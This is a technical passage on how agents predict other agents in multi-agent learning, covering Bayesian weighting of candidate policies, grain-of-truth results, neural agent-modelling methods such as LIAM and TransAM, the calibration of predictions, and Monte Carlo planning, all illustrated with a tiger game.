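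Mixing policies can itself lower the agent's score while it is unsure. If the two possible tasks were "the prize is on the left" and "the prize is on the right", an agent that gave them equal weight would open a door at random and lose 45 points on average. The best response to the same uncertainty is to listen, which loses 1 point.

*RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) used a language model to choose among the candidates in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. The teammate belonged to one of five types, such as one that mostly filled the pots and one that mostly fetched plates. For the first 20 of 400 steps, the agent played the policy that suited an ordinary teammate. A program then described the teammate's behaviour in words, including where it had spent its time. GPT-5 compared this description with typical figures for each type and with the five most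 similar examples from earlier games. The agent switched to the policy trained for the type GPT-5 chose and kept it until the end.

In the table, each cell gives the share of teammates classified correctly, followed by the average reward.

| Method | Cramped room | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the type | 188 | 272 | 188 |
| ReCollab | 0.92 / 121 | 0.77 / 182 | 0.96 / 146 |
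| GPT-5 without the examples | 0.66 / 103 | 0.39 / 150 | 0.35 / 66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.96 / 130 | 0.69 / 201 | 0.81 / 140 |
| PLASTIC (Bayesian updating) | 0.81 / 119 | 0.69 / 201 | 0.58 / 134 |
| Always the ordinary policy | 46 | 190 | 44 |

The examples made a large difference, but the language model had no clear advantage over logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that used the same behavioural measurements. In the asymmetric kitchen, ReCollab classified teammates most accurately but earned slightly less than an agent that never adapted. The averages come from only five runs, so small differences in reward may be due to chance.

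In the tests of both RecBayes and ReCollab, the correct answer was always on the list.

### When the true policy is on the list

If i gives j's true policy a starting weight of $w$, the mixture gives every possible sequence of observations at least $w$ times its true probability. This limits how wrong i's predictions can be over the whole game:

$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}[D_t] \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

Here $D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of i's next observation and i's prediction. Since $D_t$ is at least twice the square of the total variation distance between them, large errors must be rare. With a starting weight of one in a thousand, i can expect at most about 345 rounds in which its prediction is off by more than 0.1 in total variation, however long the game lasts. If i sees j's actions, this limit applies to its estimates of j's action probabilities. If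 i hears only creaks, the limit applies to its predictions of the sounds, and i also needs identifiability to infer the action probabilities from the sound probabilities.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the best-known result of this kind. They considered an infinitely repeated game in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's actions. If no player's beliefs rule out anything that can really happen, Bayesian updating eventually leads to accurate predictions of future play. Giving the true strategies some positive probability is enough to meet this condition. If all players also choose best responses to their beliefs, their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

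However, agent i can predict future play accurately without knowing what would happen if it behaved differently. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Agent i thinks that j either always cooperates or cooperates until i defects and then defects forever. As long as i cooperates, both candidates predict the same actions, so their weights never change.

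With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30 to i. Defecting forever is worth 50 if j always cooperates and 14 if j retaliates. If i starts out 60 per cent sure that j would retaliate, it expects only 28.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Its predictions are then right in every round. But if j would have cooperated whatever i did, i loses 20 points because it never tests its mistaken belief. *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) examines populations of players in this position, who see what their opponents do but not what those opponents would have done in situations that never arose.

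### When the true policy is missing

Suppose j listens with probability 0.6 and opens each door with probability 0.2, while i's list still contains only the quiet and restless candidates. With equal starting weights, i's first estimate is exactly right, because 0.6 is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, but the estimate gets worse as i gathers evidence.

Silence now has probability 0.56, so the logarithm of the odds in favour of the quiet candidate changes by an average of

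$$0.56\,\ln\frac{0.73}{0.39} + 0.44\,\ln\frac{0.135}{0.305} \approx -0.008$$

per round. In the very long run, the restless candidate wins. Until then, the outcome depends mostly on luck. After 100 rounds, there is a nearly 70 per cent chance that i is more than 95 per cent sure of one candidate or the other. Whichever it is, the estimation error is close to 0.2.

In general, if $f$ is the true distribution of observations and candidates 1 and 2 predict $f_1$ and $f_2$, the average change in the log odds in favour of candidate 1 is

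$$\sum_o f(o)\,\ln\frac{f_1(o)}{f_2(o)} = D(f \,\|\, f_2) - D(f \,\|\, f_1)$$

The weight therefore moves to the candidate whose predicted observations have the smallest divergence from the real ones. In the example, the favored candidate changes at a listening probability of about 0.61.

The candidate whose predicted observations are closest to the true ones can still be badly wrong about j's actions. Suppose j waits until one side leads by two growls before opening a door. It listens 73 per cent of the time, so i hears silence in about 67 per cent of rounds and soon becomes almost certain of the quiet candidate. Under that candidate, the probability of j opening a door is always 0.2. When j has listened twice since its last opening, the true probability is 0.745, so the estimation error is 0.545. Further data only make i more confident in the wrong candidate.

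A list that lacks the true policy can still be useful. Albrecht and Stone report that Barrett and colleagues' agent did well in a pursuit game without the true policies on its list, as long as the list contained similar enough policies. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) describes a planner that accepts any list its user supplies, even one without the true policies. Albrecht and colleagues later proved that a form of optimality still holds if the game with the assumed policies and the real game match step by step in a precise sense.

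Agent i can also replace the list with a continuous family of policies. Hoang and Low (2013), in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, describe j's behaviour by parameters $\lambda$ of any kind. If i has seen j take action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n_{s,a}$ times, its belief about the parameters is

$$b'(\lambda) \propto b(\lambda) \prod_{s,a} P(a \mid s,\lambda)^{\,n_{s,a}}$$

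A few parameters can cover many situations. Hoang and Low give the example of human drivers, whose behaviour in different situations may depend on the same small set of traits. In the tiger game, $\lambda$ could be the probability of listening. The family would include the player who listens with probability 0.6, but not the player who waits for a lead of two growls, because that player has a memory.

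### When both agents are learning

Agent i's list could in principle include every computable policy. Even this list may leave out j's policy if j is also learning about i, because a best response to a list of policies is often more complex than any policy on it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every policy on the list cooperates until a set time, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any belief about these policies is itself on the list, so two agents using the list can both be right about each other. This no longer holds if we add Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, because the best response is then not on the list.

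Matching pennies poses a more basic problem. Two players, i and j, each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If i follows a fixed pattern and j learns to predict it, j can win every round. But if i could predict j equally well, i would change its choice. Both can predict correctly and play best responses only if they choose at random, and a player that maximises its expected payoff has no reason to do that unless it expects the same payoff from both sides.

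The economist John Nachbar turned this difficulty into impossibility theorems. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise them, no set of policies for games like matching pennies can meet all of these conditions:

- Each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
- The set still contains a policy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the actions.
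- For every random policy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives at least some minimum probability.
- Each agent can always find a nearly best response in the set.

Foster and Young, in *Impossibility of predicting* (2012), describe simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. Wyeth and colleagues explain that if chance shifts every payoff slightly, a player choosing heads or tails almost never finds the two exactly equally good. The players therefore don't randomise, so they must either predict badly or pass up chances to win.

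Leike and colleagues found a way around these results by giving all agents access to a "reflective oracle". This is an imaginary device that answers questions about whether a program will produce a given output with more than a given probability. The program may itself consult the oracle, which can lead to paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program produces each output half the time.

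The set of policies that programs can compute with such an oracle includes every ordinary computable policy. It also includes best responses to beliefs about the set itself, so each agent can give the other's actual policy a positive weight, known as a grain of truth. This does not contradict Nachbar's theorems, because some of the set's random policies have no suitable deterministic counterpart, which violates the third condition.

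Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. In a known repeated game, Bayesian agents with these beliefs eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. If the agents don't know the rules of the game either, a grain of truth may not be enough to reach an equilibrium, because an agent may never try an action that it wrongly believes to be disastrous. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then draws again. With this method, the agents explore enough to approach an equilibrium.

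These results show that mutual learning is logically possible, but they do not provide a practical method. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles more and more closely, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is. All the agents also have to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify.

### Testing a candidate

The weights only compare candidates with one another, so i can be almost certain of one that is false. To detect this, i has to compare each candidate's predictions with the evidence. Take again the player who listens with probability 0.6, and suppose i hears 56 silences in 100 rounds. The quiet candidate predicts 73, with a standard deviation of 4.4, and the restless one predicts 39, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The observed count is about 3.8 standard deviations from the first prediction and 3.5 from the second, so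 i should reject both candidates. It cannot tell this from the weights, which favour the restless candidate by about two to one.

Counting silences works only for policies without a memory. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a more general test for an agent that can see j's actions:

1. For each past round, draw an action from the candidate policy, given what had happened up to then.
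2. Score the real and the simulated actions, for instance by how probable each action was compared with the candidate's most probable one.
3. Simulate more sequences of actions to learn how much such scores differ by chance.
4. Reject the candidate if the real actions score too differently from the simulated ones.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first used players whose action probabilities changed randomly from round to round. Over 10,000 rounds, the test was nearly always right with most combinations of scores, even with 20 possible actions, and 50 simulated sequences were enough. A score based only on overall action frequencies almost never detected a false candidate, because all these players had the same long-run frequencies.

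The results were less consistent when j reacted to i's moves. The test usually accepted true candidates, but it often failed to reject false ones. A policy can have many branches, and i sees only those that its own actions lead to, as in the prisoner's dilemma example. When i acted at random, it saw more branches and the test became much better at rejecting false decision trees, although it still missed many false neural networks.

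The test also requires that i can work out the information j acts on from its own history. In the tiger game, i sees neither j's actions nor the growls j hears, so it would have to simulate its own observations instead. If i rejects every candidate, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that it construct a new one or use a cautious plan that does not rely on a model of j.

### When the other agent changes its policy

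A candidate can also become false during the game. Suppose j follows the quiet candidate for 100 rounds and then switches to the restless one. By then, the odds in favour of the quiet candidate are typically about 20 billion to one, and i needs about 94 more rounds to bring them back to even. In the meantime, i expects j to open a door in 20 per cent of rounds, but j does so in 60 per cent.

Agent i can avoid this by allowing for the possibility that j switches candidates. If it assumes a 1 per cent chance of a switch between rounds, it moves 1 per cent of each candidate's weight to the other before every update. The odds then never exceed 99 to 1 before an observation, and i needs fewer than 20 rounds on average to notice the change. However, some doubt always remains, even if j never switches.

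Some agents switch policies all the time. Albrecht and colleagues allow j to draw a new policy at random in every round, and in earlier experiments Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used this idea for people who might alternate between simple strategies. The usual way of updating the weights can then fail. If j tosses a coin each round to choose between the quiet and the restless candidate, it listens with probability 0.6 overall, and i's weights drift towards a single candidate as before, even though j uses each candidate half the time. Agent i can estimate these shares with expectation-maximisation by treating j's choice of candidate in each round as missing data.

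If j changes to a policy that is not on the list, i has to revise the list. Foster and Young, in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, study players who frequently test their current hypothesis against the opponent's recent actions and adopt a new one when it fails. Using only recent actions prevents a long record of correct predictions from hiding the change, but it leaves less evidence for each test. With 20 rounds of creaks instead of 100, the creaks from the player who listens with probability 0.6 would typically be only about 1.7 standard deviations from the quiet candidate's prediction, so i would usually not reject that candidate.

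## How do neural networks learn to predict other agents from local observations?

To weigh candidate policies for agent j with Bayes' rule, agent i needs to know what each candidate would do and how reliable its own observations are. A neural network can learn to predict j without this knowledge. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with what many versions of j actually observed and did. After training, the network has to predict j from i's observations alone. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), a design for this that later work has built on.

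### The encoder and the decoder

LIAM works as follows:

1. At the start of each training episode, the program picks j's policy at random from a fixed set, without telling i which one it picked. Papoudakis and colleagues used ten policies in each game.
2. At every step, an encoder turns i's history into a vector $z_t$, a short list of numbers. The encoder is a recurrent network, which means that it has a memory and updates it with i's latest action and observation.
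3. A decoder receives only $z_t$. From it, the decoder guesses what j is perceiving and gives a probability for each action j might take.
4. The program compares these outputs with j's real observation and action, and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error.
5. Meanwhile, i's policy receives i's observation and $z_t$, and improves by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward.
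6. After training, the program discards the decoder. Agent i computes $z_t$ from its own history and acts on it.

The encoder can reduce the error only by putting into $z_t$ whatever i's history reveals about j. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\lVert \hat o(z_t) - o_{j,t}\rVert^2 - \ln \hat q(a_{j,t}\mid z_t)\Big]$$

where $\hat o(z_t)$ is the decoder's guess at j's observation $o_{j,t}$, and $\hat q(a_{j,t}\mid z_t)$ is the probability that the decoder gave to the action j actually took. The second term is called the log loss. It is zero if the decoder was certain of the right action, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

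### What the log loss estimates

Take all the moments in training at which i has the same history $h_i$, and let $P(a_j \mid h_i)$ be the true probability of each action by j at those moments. The average log loss is then

$$-\sum_{a_j} P(a_j\mid h_i)\ln \hat q(a_j\mid h_i) = -\sum_{a_j} P(a_j\mid h_i)\ln P(a_j\mid h_i) + D(P\,\|\,\hat q)$$

The first part on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when $\hat q$ equals $P$. A flexible enough network with enough data would therefore output j's action distribution given i's history. Writing $\pi_k$ for the policies in the training set, this distribution is

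$$P(a_j\mid h_i) = \sum_k P(k\mid h_i)\sum_{h_j} P(h_j\mid h_i,k)\,\pi_k(a_j\mid h_j)$$

This is the same average that i would get from a list of candidate policies. The training set acts as the list, and each policy's share of the training episodes acts as its starting weight. For example, suppose that in half the episodes j follows the quiet candidate from the last section, which listens with probability 0.8, and in the other half the restless one, which listens with probability 0.4. After one silence, a perfectly trained network would predict that j listens next with probability 0.661, the same value Bayes' rule gives, without being given the accuracy of the creaks.

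Agent i's own policy keeps changing while the encoder learns. This doesn't bias the estimate, because i chooses its actions using only its own history, which the formula already conditions on. The changing policy does affect how often each history occurs, and so which histories appear most in the network's training data.

The squared error on j's observations, by contrast, is lowest when the network predicts the average observation. If j is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, the predicted position with the lowest error is halfway between them, which may be inside a wall. For a feature coded as 0 or 1, such as whether j heard a growl from the left, the average is the probability that the feature is 1.

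### What LIAM can work out

In one game that Papoudakis and colleagues used, two agents, i and j, must each walk to the landmark of their own colour. Each agent sees only the other's colour, so it depends on the other's messages. Because j's observation includes i's colour, the decoder has to predict that colour when it predicts what j observes. In one episode, the decoder gave blue the highest probability after seven steps, and i set off towards the blue landmark. As i kept sending messages and observing j's reactions, the prediction changed to red, the correct colour. After ten steps, the decoder correctly predicted both i's colour and j's actions more than 90 per cent of the time.

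Prediction was less accurate in level-based foraging, in which two agents gather food on a grid and can collect some of it only together, and in predator-prey, in which i was the prey. In both games, j was often out of i's sight. Still, in all three games, i's rewards were closer to those of a version that received j's observations and actions during play than to those of a version with a memory but no model of j.

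Papoudakis and colleagues point out that if j's actions don't affect what i observes, the encoder can learn only an average over the training policies. Labels from training can teach i how to interpret its observations, but only if those observations contain information about j's actions.

### Transformers, teams and mixtures

In *TransAM*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) replaced the recurrent encoder with a transformer, which can directly use any step in a stretch of i's recent history instead of relying on a running memory. They tested TransAM in predator-prey, level-based foraging, Overcooked, and cooperative navigation, in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. It matched or exceeded an "oracle" that was given the other agents' observations and actions, and LIAM did about as well.

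An agent with extra information can always ignore it, so a perfectly trained oracle could not have done worse than TransAM. The oracle's result must therefore reflect how well it learned to use the information. It does not show that TransAM predicted perfectly, and in cooperative navigation it was wrong about roughly one action in seven. Wallace and colleagues also tried several changes to the design in that game:

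| Version | Actions predicted correctly | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| TransAM | 85.7% | −48.76 |
| merges i's reward, action and observation into one input | 78.7% | −48.94 |
| predicts actions but not observations | 72.1% | −49.93 |
| averages its vectors over the recent history | 61.7% | −49.37 |

The last version lost 24 percentage points of accuracy, but its return was only about 1 per cent worse. Wallace and colleagues found that one rival method predicted actions at least as well as TransAM in three of the four games, yet earned the lowest returns in most of them.

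*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to teams in which the program controls several members and the rest are strangers. A small game shows why this is a separate problem. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. If two strangers each choose 1 with probability 1/3, a single controlled agent wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does. If the program controls two agents and both choose 1 independently with the same probability, the team wins at most 4/9 of the time. If one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins 2/3 of the time. The controlled agents therefore need different roles as well as knowledge of the stranger's action distribution.

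In POAM, a method by Wang and colleagues, each controlled agent has a vector that summarises all its teammates. They trained POAM with five kinds of teammate, in a predator-prey game and four battles from the video game StarCraft II. It ended with higher returns than the other methods tested in three of the five tasks. In the other two, the same method without the encoder and decoder eventually caught up, which makes sense because the vector only contains information already in the agent's history. Training an agent as the only controlled member of a team and then using copies of it, which amounts to LIAM, did not work consistently. None of the comparisons included a version that saw the teammates' data during play, so the gap between POAM and such a version is unknown. The method in *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) generally outperformed POAM on the same tasks by changing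 how training credits each agent for the team's results.

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIX, a stronger method for a single controlled agent. Its four encoders are trained to predict, respectively, the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, future states of the game, and i's own future rewards. Another network learns to mix the encoders' output vectors so that i earns more reward. MIX broadly matched or outperformed LIAM and two other methods in Kuhn poker, predator-prey, level-based foraging and a football game with six opponents. In Kuhn poker, LIAM did about as well as MIX, and the mixture relied most on opponents' observations and future states, because the opponent's hidden card is what matters in that game. In two of the other games, i's future rewards mattered most. Each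 encoder, including the one that predicted actions, did badly in at least one game when used alone. Again, the paper did not compare its method with an agent that saw the opponents' data during play.

### Learning without the other agent's data

LIAM, TransAM and POAM all need the other agents' true actions and observations as training labels. A program can record these in a simulator, and a company can record them from its own robots, but they are not usually available for a rival trader or a stranger's car. The labels serve the same purpose as the known observation probabilities that Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's agent used.

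Without labels, the decoder can predict i's own next observation and action instead of j's. When Papoudakis and colleagues tried this in the landmark game, it got the lowest reward of all the versions they tested. A method that predicted i's next observation and reward also did worse than LIAM.

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar vectors to things that belong together, such as two parts of the same episode, and different vectors to things that don't. According to Wallace and colleagues, Ma and colleagues (2024) used it to learn about other agents' policies directly from i's observations. The contrastive method that Papoudakis and colleagues compared with LIAM still used j's data as labels in training, and it achieved lower returns than LIAM.

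MIX's reward encoder is also contrastive and needs only i's own data. It is trained to produce a vector that matches the rewards i went on to receive more closely than rewards from other moments. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify i's opponent from this vector well above chance, and more accurately than from an untrained encoder's vector. Agents can also learn about their partners when the task's reward is their only training signal. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) found that the memory of agents trained only to serve soup came to encode how fast their partners worked, especially if the agents could assign the partners' tasks.

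None of these label-free vectors contains action probabilities. They can separate a quiet player from a restless one, but i can't tell from them that the quiet player listens 80 per cent of the time. To estimate that probability, i needs at least some labelled examples or a known link between j's actions and i's own observations.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When it gives a 20 per cent chance that agent j opens a door, j should open one about 20 per cent of the time. A good predictor also has to tell different situations apart, because a predictor that always repeats j's overall action frequencies is calibrated too.

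Researchers usually score the decoder in ways that do not test calibration. Papoudakis and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues report how often the most probable action was right, and Wang and colleagues report the average probability given to the action that a teammate took. Consider again the network that has heard one silence and faces either the quiet or the restless player. The true probabilities are 0.661 for listening and 0.170 for each door. This is how three possible predictions would score:

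| Prediction: listens, each door | Accuracy | Average probability given to j's real action | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.661, 0.170 (correct) | 66% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 0.80, 0.10 | 66% | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 0.98, 0.01 | 66% | 0.65 | 1.58 |

Accuracy is the same for all three predictions, and the average probability is highest for the worst one. Only the log loss identifies the correct prediction. So the rise in average probability that Wang and colleagues find during an episode may come from the network learning about its teammates, or it may partly come from growing overconfidence.

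This matters when i plans with the predicted probabilities. In the earlier case, i believes "tiger left" with probability 0.85, then hears a growl and a creak from the left with one step remaining. With the correct probabilities, its belief rises only to 0.878, so it listens. If it uses the overconfident ones instead, it dismisses the creak as a false alarm and its belief rises to 0.956, so it opens the right door. It expects to gain 5.2 points but loses 3.4 on average.

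### Agents unlike those in training

At best, a network is calibrated for the mixture of agents it trained with. If i always meets the restless player, the network will overestimate how often j listens until i has heard enough to tell which player j is. If j is a player that never appeared in training, i again faces the problem of a missing candidate, which is harder to diagnose here because i has no list of policies to inspect.

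Wang and colleagues tested POAM with new teammates trained by the same five algorithms but from different random seeds. Returns were lower than with familiar teammates, but POAM still did significantly better than the version that doesn't model its teammates in three of the five tasks, and slightly better in the other two. The findings were similar when the new teammates came from algorithms that hadn't been used in POAM's training. MIX also got lower returns against unfamiliar opponents, but it generally matched or beat the methods it was compared with. These unfamiliar agents had still been trained in similar ways on the same game, so they are a mild test of how the networks would cope with a person.

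### Language models as predictors

Language models are trained on text about many kinds of behaviour, so they might be able to predict agents they weren't trained on. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this in a game of hide-and-seek with two actions and 50 rounds per match. The seeker wins a round if both players choose the same action; otherwise the hider wins. The model sees every past action, but not the opponent's type or beliefs. The opponents are programs, some of which predict the model's choices and reason about how it is predicting theirs. Because the programs' exact action probabilities are known, the study could compare them directly with the model's forecasts.

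With two actions, the estimation error is the difference between the forecast and the true probability, reported here as a root-mean-square average. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, started with an error of 0.28 even though its prompt described the opponent's type and settings, which is worse than the 0.24 from always answering 0.5. Training on the true probabilities reduced the error to 0.10. In new matches, the error was 0.11 with the description and 0.23 without it. Further training with the description left out of half the examples reduced the error on prompts without the description to 0.18, compared with 0.22 after the same amount of training with the description always present. The improvement was uneven, and forecasts of the simplest learning opponent got worse.

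GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had a similar difficulty. When it inferred how likely the opponent thought each of GPT-5.4's moves to be, its answers were less accurate than answering 0.5 every time. When Xie and colleagues supplied the opponent's true beliefs, the error in the model's action forecasts fell from 0.21 to 0.12, and the share of best choices rose from 67 to 96 per cent. The model may not have needed any deep understanding to use these beliefs, because a simple rule can turn the opponent's belief into its likely move. Working out the belief from the history was harder.

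Good play did not imply good forecasts either. Training Qwen on good moves improved its results in both roles against an opponent that models other learners. But on a small set of test matches, the trained model's forecasts had an error of 0.36, compared with 0.23 for a constant forecast of 0.5. A player can win this game with very poor probabilities because every forecast on the correct side of 0.5 leads to the same choice.

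*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where the partner's actions are often hidden. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by a language model, tidy a house and cannot send each other messages. In some conditions, each can see what the other is doing when they are in the same room. In tests of four language models on 1,000 tasks, asking a model to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. Part of this effect could come from the longer prompt, which also described the partner's possible actions.

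The predictions were rough. Even when given full information about the house, the two Llama models named the wrong type of next action more than half the time. Extra information helped the models name the type of action, such as picking something up, much more than the object or place involved. Some correct answers only described what the partner was already doing. The models also had to name a single action, so they could not indicate that two actions were equally likely.

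### A vector or explicit probabilities

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, argue that putting a prediction into words commits an agent to one guess, whereas a vector can keep several possibilities open. Their design resembles LIAM's. Before reasoning about its own move, a language model produces ten vectors from what it can see. During training, these have to match ten vectors taken from its partner's private reasoning, which is an even more demanding kind of label than the partner's actions. The average scores in Overcooked were as follows:

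| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| untrained model | 94.7 |
| trained to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| told the partner's real intention and next action | 117.7 |

The vectors closed about half the gap between the untrained model and the fully informed one, and the verbal descriptions about an eighth. Training used only copies of the same model as partners, but the advantage over the untrained model persisted with an unfamiliar partner, GPT-5.4. Sivakumaran and colleagues did not include a list of probabilities in this comparison, which would also keep several possibilities open.

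A vector suits a policy that has learned to react to it. The vector can hold anything useful about j, including what j perceives or where j is heading, and i only has to run the network. But the numbers have no meaning outside that policy, so i cannot use them in the belief update or to work out what would happen if it tried something new.

A planner needs explicit probabilities, and i can get them from LIAM by keeping the decoder. But these probabilities don't show how j's action depends on the hidden state. For the player who waits for a lead of two growls, a network may correctly predict that j opens the right-hand door with an overall probability of 0.136, although j opens it far more often when the tiger is on the left. A planner that uses 0.136 for both tiger positions would learn nothing about the tiger's location from j's choice. One remedy is to give the decoder the true state as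 an extra input during training, when it is available. The planner can then use the decoder to get j's action probabilities under each state it considers possible.

To look several steps ahead, agent i also needs predictions for situations that have not happened yet, so it has to run the network on imagined histories. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues describe one such method, OMIS, by Jing and colleagues (2024). A transformer predicts the opponents' actions. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate how the game might continue. Unlike LIAM, OMIS requires the agent to see what its opponents do during play.

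## How is a plan computed from the estimates?

Once agent i can predict j's actions in situations that have not happened yet, it can plan by working out how the game might continue. The value equation of an I-POMDP defines the best plan. Solving it exactly requires considering every action i could take, every reply by j and every sound i could hear, and the number of combinations multiplies with each step. Planners for larger problems therefore usually simulate a sample of possible futures and average the results.

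### Simulating the other agent

Silver and Veness introduced POMCP, the best-known method of this kind, for a single agent in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. POMCP is a form of Monte Carlo tree search in which each node of the tree is a history $h$, a sequence of actions and observations that the agent might go through. Each node stores the number of visits, $N(h)$, and the average return of the simulations that passed through it, $V(h)$. POMCP needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. The simulator takes a state and an action and produces a new state, an observation and a reward.

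Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter (2023), in *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning*, adapted POMCP for an agent that has a list of candidate policies for the others. As in the interactive particle filter, i's belief is a collection of particles. Each particle contains a state of the world, a candidate policy for j and a history that j may have had. One simulation works like this:

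1. Draw a particle from i's belief.
2. Choose an action for i, and draw an action for j from the particle's policy, given j's history in that particle.
3. Feed both actions to the simulator, which returns the new state, what each agent perceives, and i's reward.
4. Add j's action and observation to j's history, and follow the branch of the tree that matches i's action and observation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the simulation reaches a history that is not in the tree yet. Add it, and estimate the rest of the return, for instance by playing random actions to the end.
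6. Work back up the path, adding up the discounted rewards and updating the counts and averages.

When the time is up, i takes the action that it tried most often at the top of the tree.

Suppose i draws a particle in which the tiger is on the left, and j waits for a lead of two growls and has heard one from the left. In the simulation, both agents listen, and the simulator draws a growl for each. If j's growl comes from the left, j will open the door on the right in the next simulated step. The tree branches only on what i does and hears, so i's plan cannot depend on j's growl, which i would not hear in the real game.

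In step 2, POMCP balances an action's average return against how rarely the program has tried it. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

where $ha$ is the history $h$ followed by action $a$, and $c$ sets the weight given to exploring. Suppose $c$ is 20 and the program has run 100 simulations. Ninety began with listening and returned 1 on average, five began with the right door and returned −6, and five began with the left door and returned −80. The scores are 5.5, 13.2 and −60.8, so the next simulation opens the right door, although listening looks better so far. As the right door's count grows, its bonus shrinks.

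i also uses these simulations to update its belief. After acting and hearing something in the real game, it keeps only the particles from simulations in which it took the same action and heard the same sounds. A candidate policy that rarely leads to those sounds loses most of its particles, so the remaining particles approximate the result of Bayes' rule. An unlikely observation can leave too few particles. In the earlier case of a growl and a creak from the left, the sounds had a probability of only about 0.04 if j listens with probability 0.966, so i would have to discard about 24 of every 25 simulated particles. Silver and Veness suggest adding slightly altered copies of the remaining particles when there are too few.

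Silver and Veness prove that the values in the tree converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, if the belief is correct. Schwartz and colleagues extend the proof to their method, so its plan approaches the best possible one given i's list of candidate policies and their starting weights. The proof does not guarantee that this plan will work well against j if j's policy is missing from the list.

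It also gives little information about the plan that i has after a few seconds. Random play often estimates a position's value poorly, so Schwartz and colleagues guide the search with a set of ready-made policies for i. Before the game, each of these plays 1,000 simulated games against each candidate for j. The search then favours the actions of the policies that did well against the candidate in the current particle, and it uses those policies' value estimates instead of random play.

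The tests used grid games about driving, pursuit and hunting prey, the largest with four agents and about $10^{14}$ states. Each of the other agents followed one of four or five neural-network policies, all on i's list. With 0.1 to 20 seconds per move, the method earned more reward in every game than an earlier planner given the same time. In two games it eventually matched an agent that knew j's policy and used the best stock policy against it. With 20 seconds per move, it searched about 13 steps ahead, compared with about 5 for the earlier planner. More planning time also allowed more particles, which brought i's estimate of j's action distribution closer to the true distribution.

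### One average or several possible agents

A simpler planner would average the candidates and then simulate a single j with the averaged probabilities. As in the earlier counting example, the average is enough for one move but can give wrong predictions over several, because j's actions all come from the same policy and are therefore correlated.

Suppose i can hear growls but not creaks. It thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that j never touches the doors, and that otherwise j opens a door on every move. An averaged j opens a door with probability 0.75 on each move, whatever it did before. The difference affects how far i can trust a run of growls from the left:

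| Growls from the left in a row | Belief in "tiger left", candidates kept apart | Belief with an averaged j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.915 | 0.894 |
| 4 | 0.937 | 0.894 |

Growls agree less often when the tiger keeps moving, so three matching growls in a row are some evidence that j is not opening doors, in which case all three help locate the tiger. After three such growls, if i has one step left, opening the right door gains 0.7 points on average. If i plans with an averaged j instead, its belief never reaches 0.9, however many growls agree. Opening a door would then lose more points on average than listening, and i would learn nothing from it, so i listens for the whole game.

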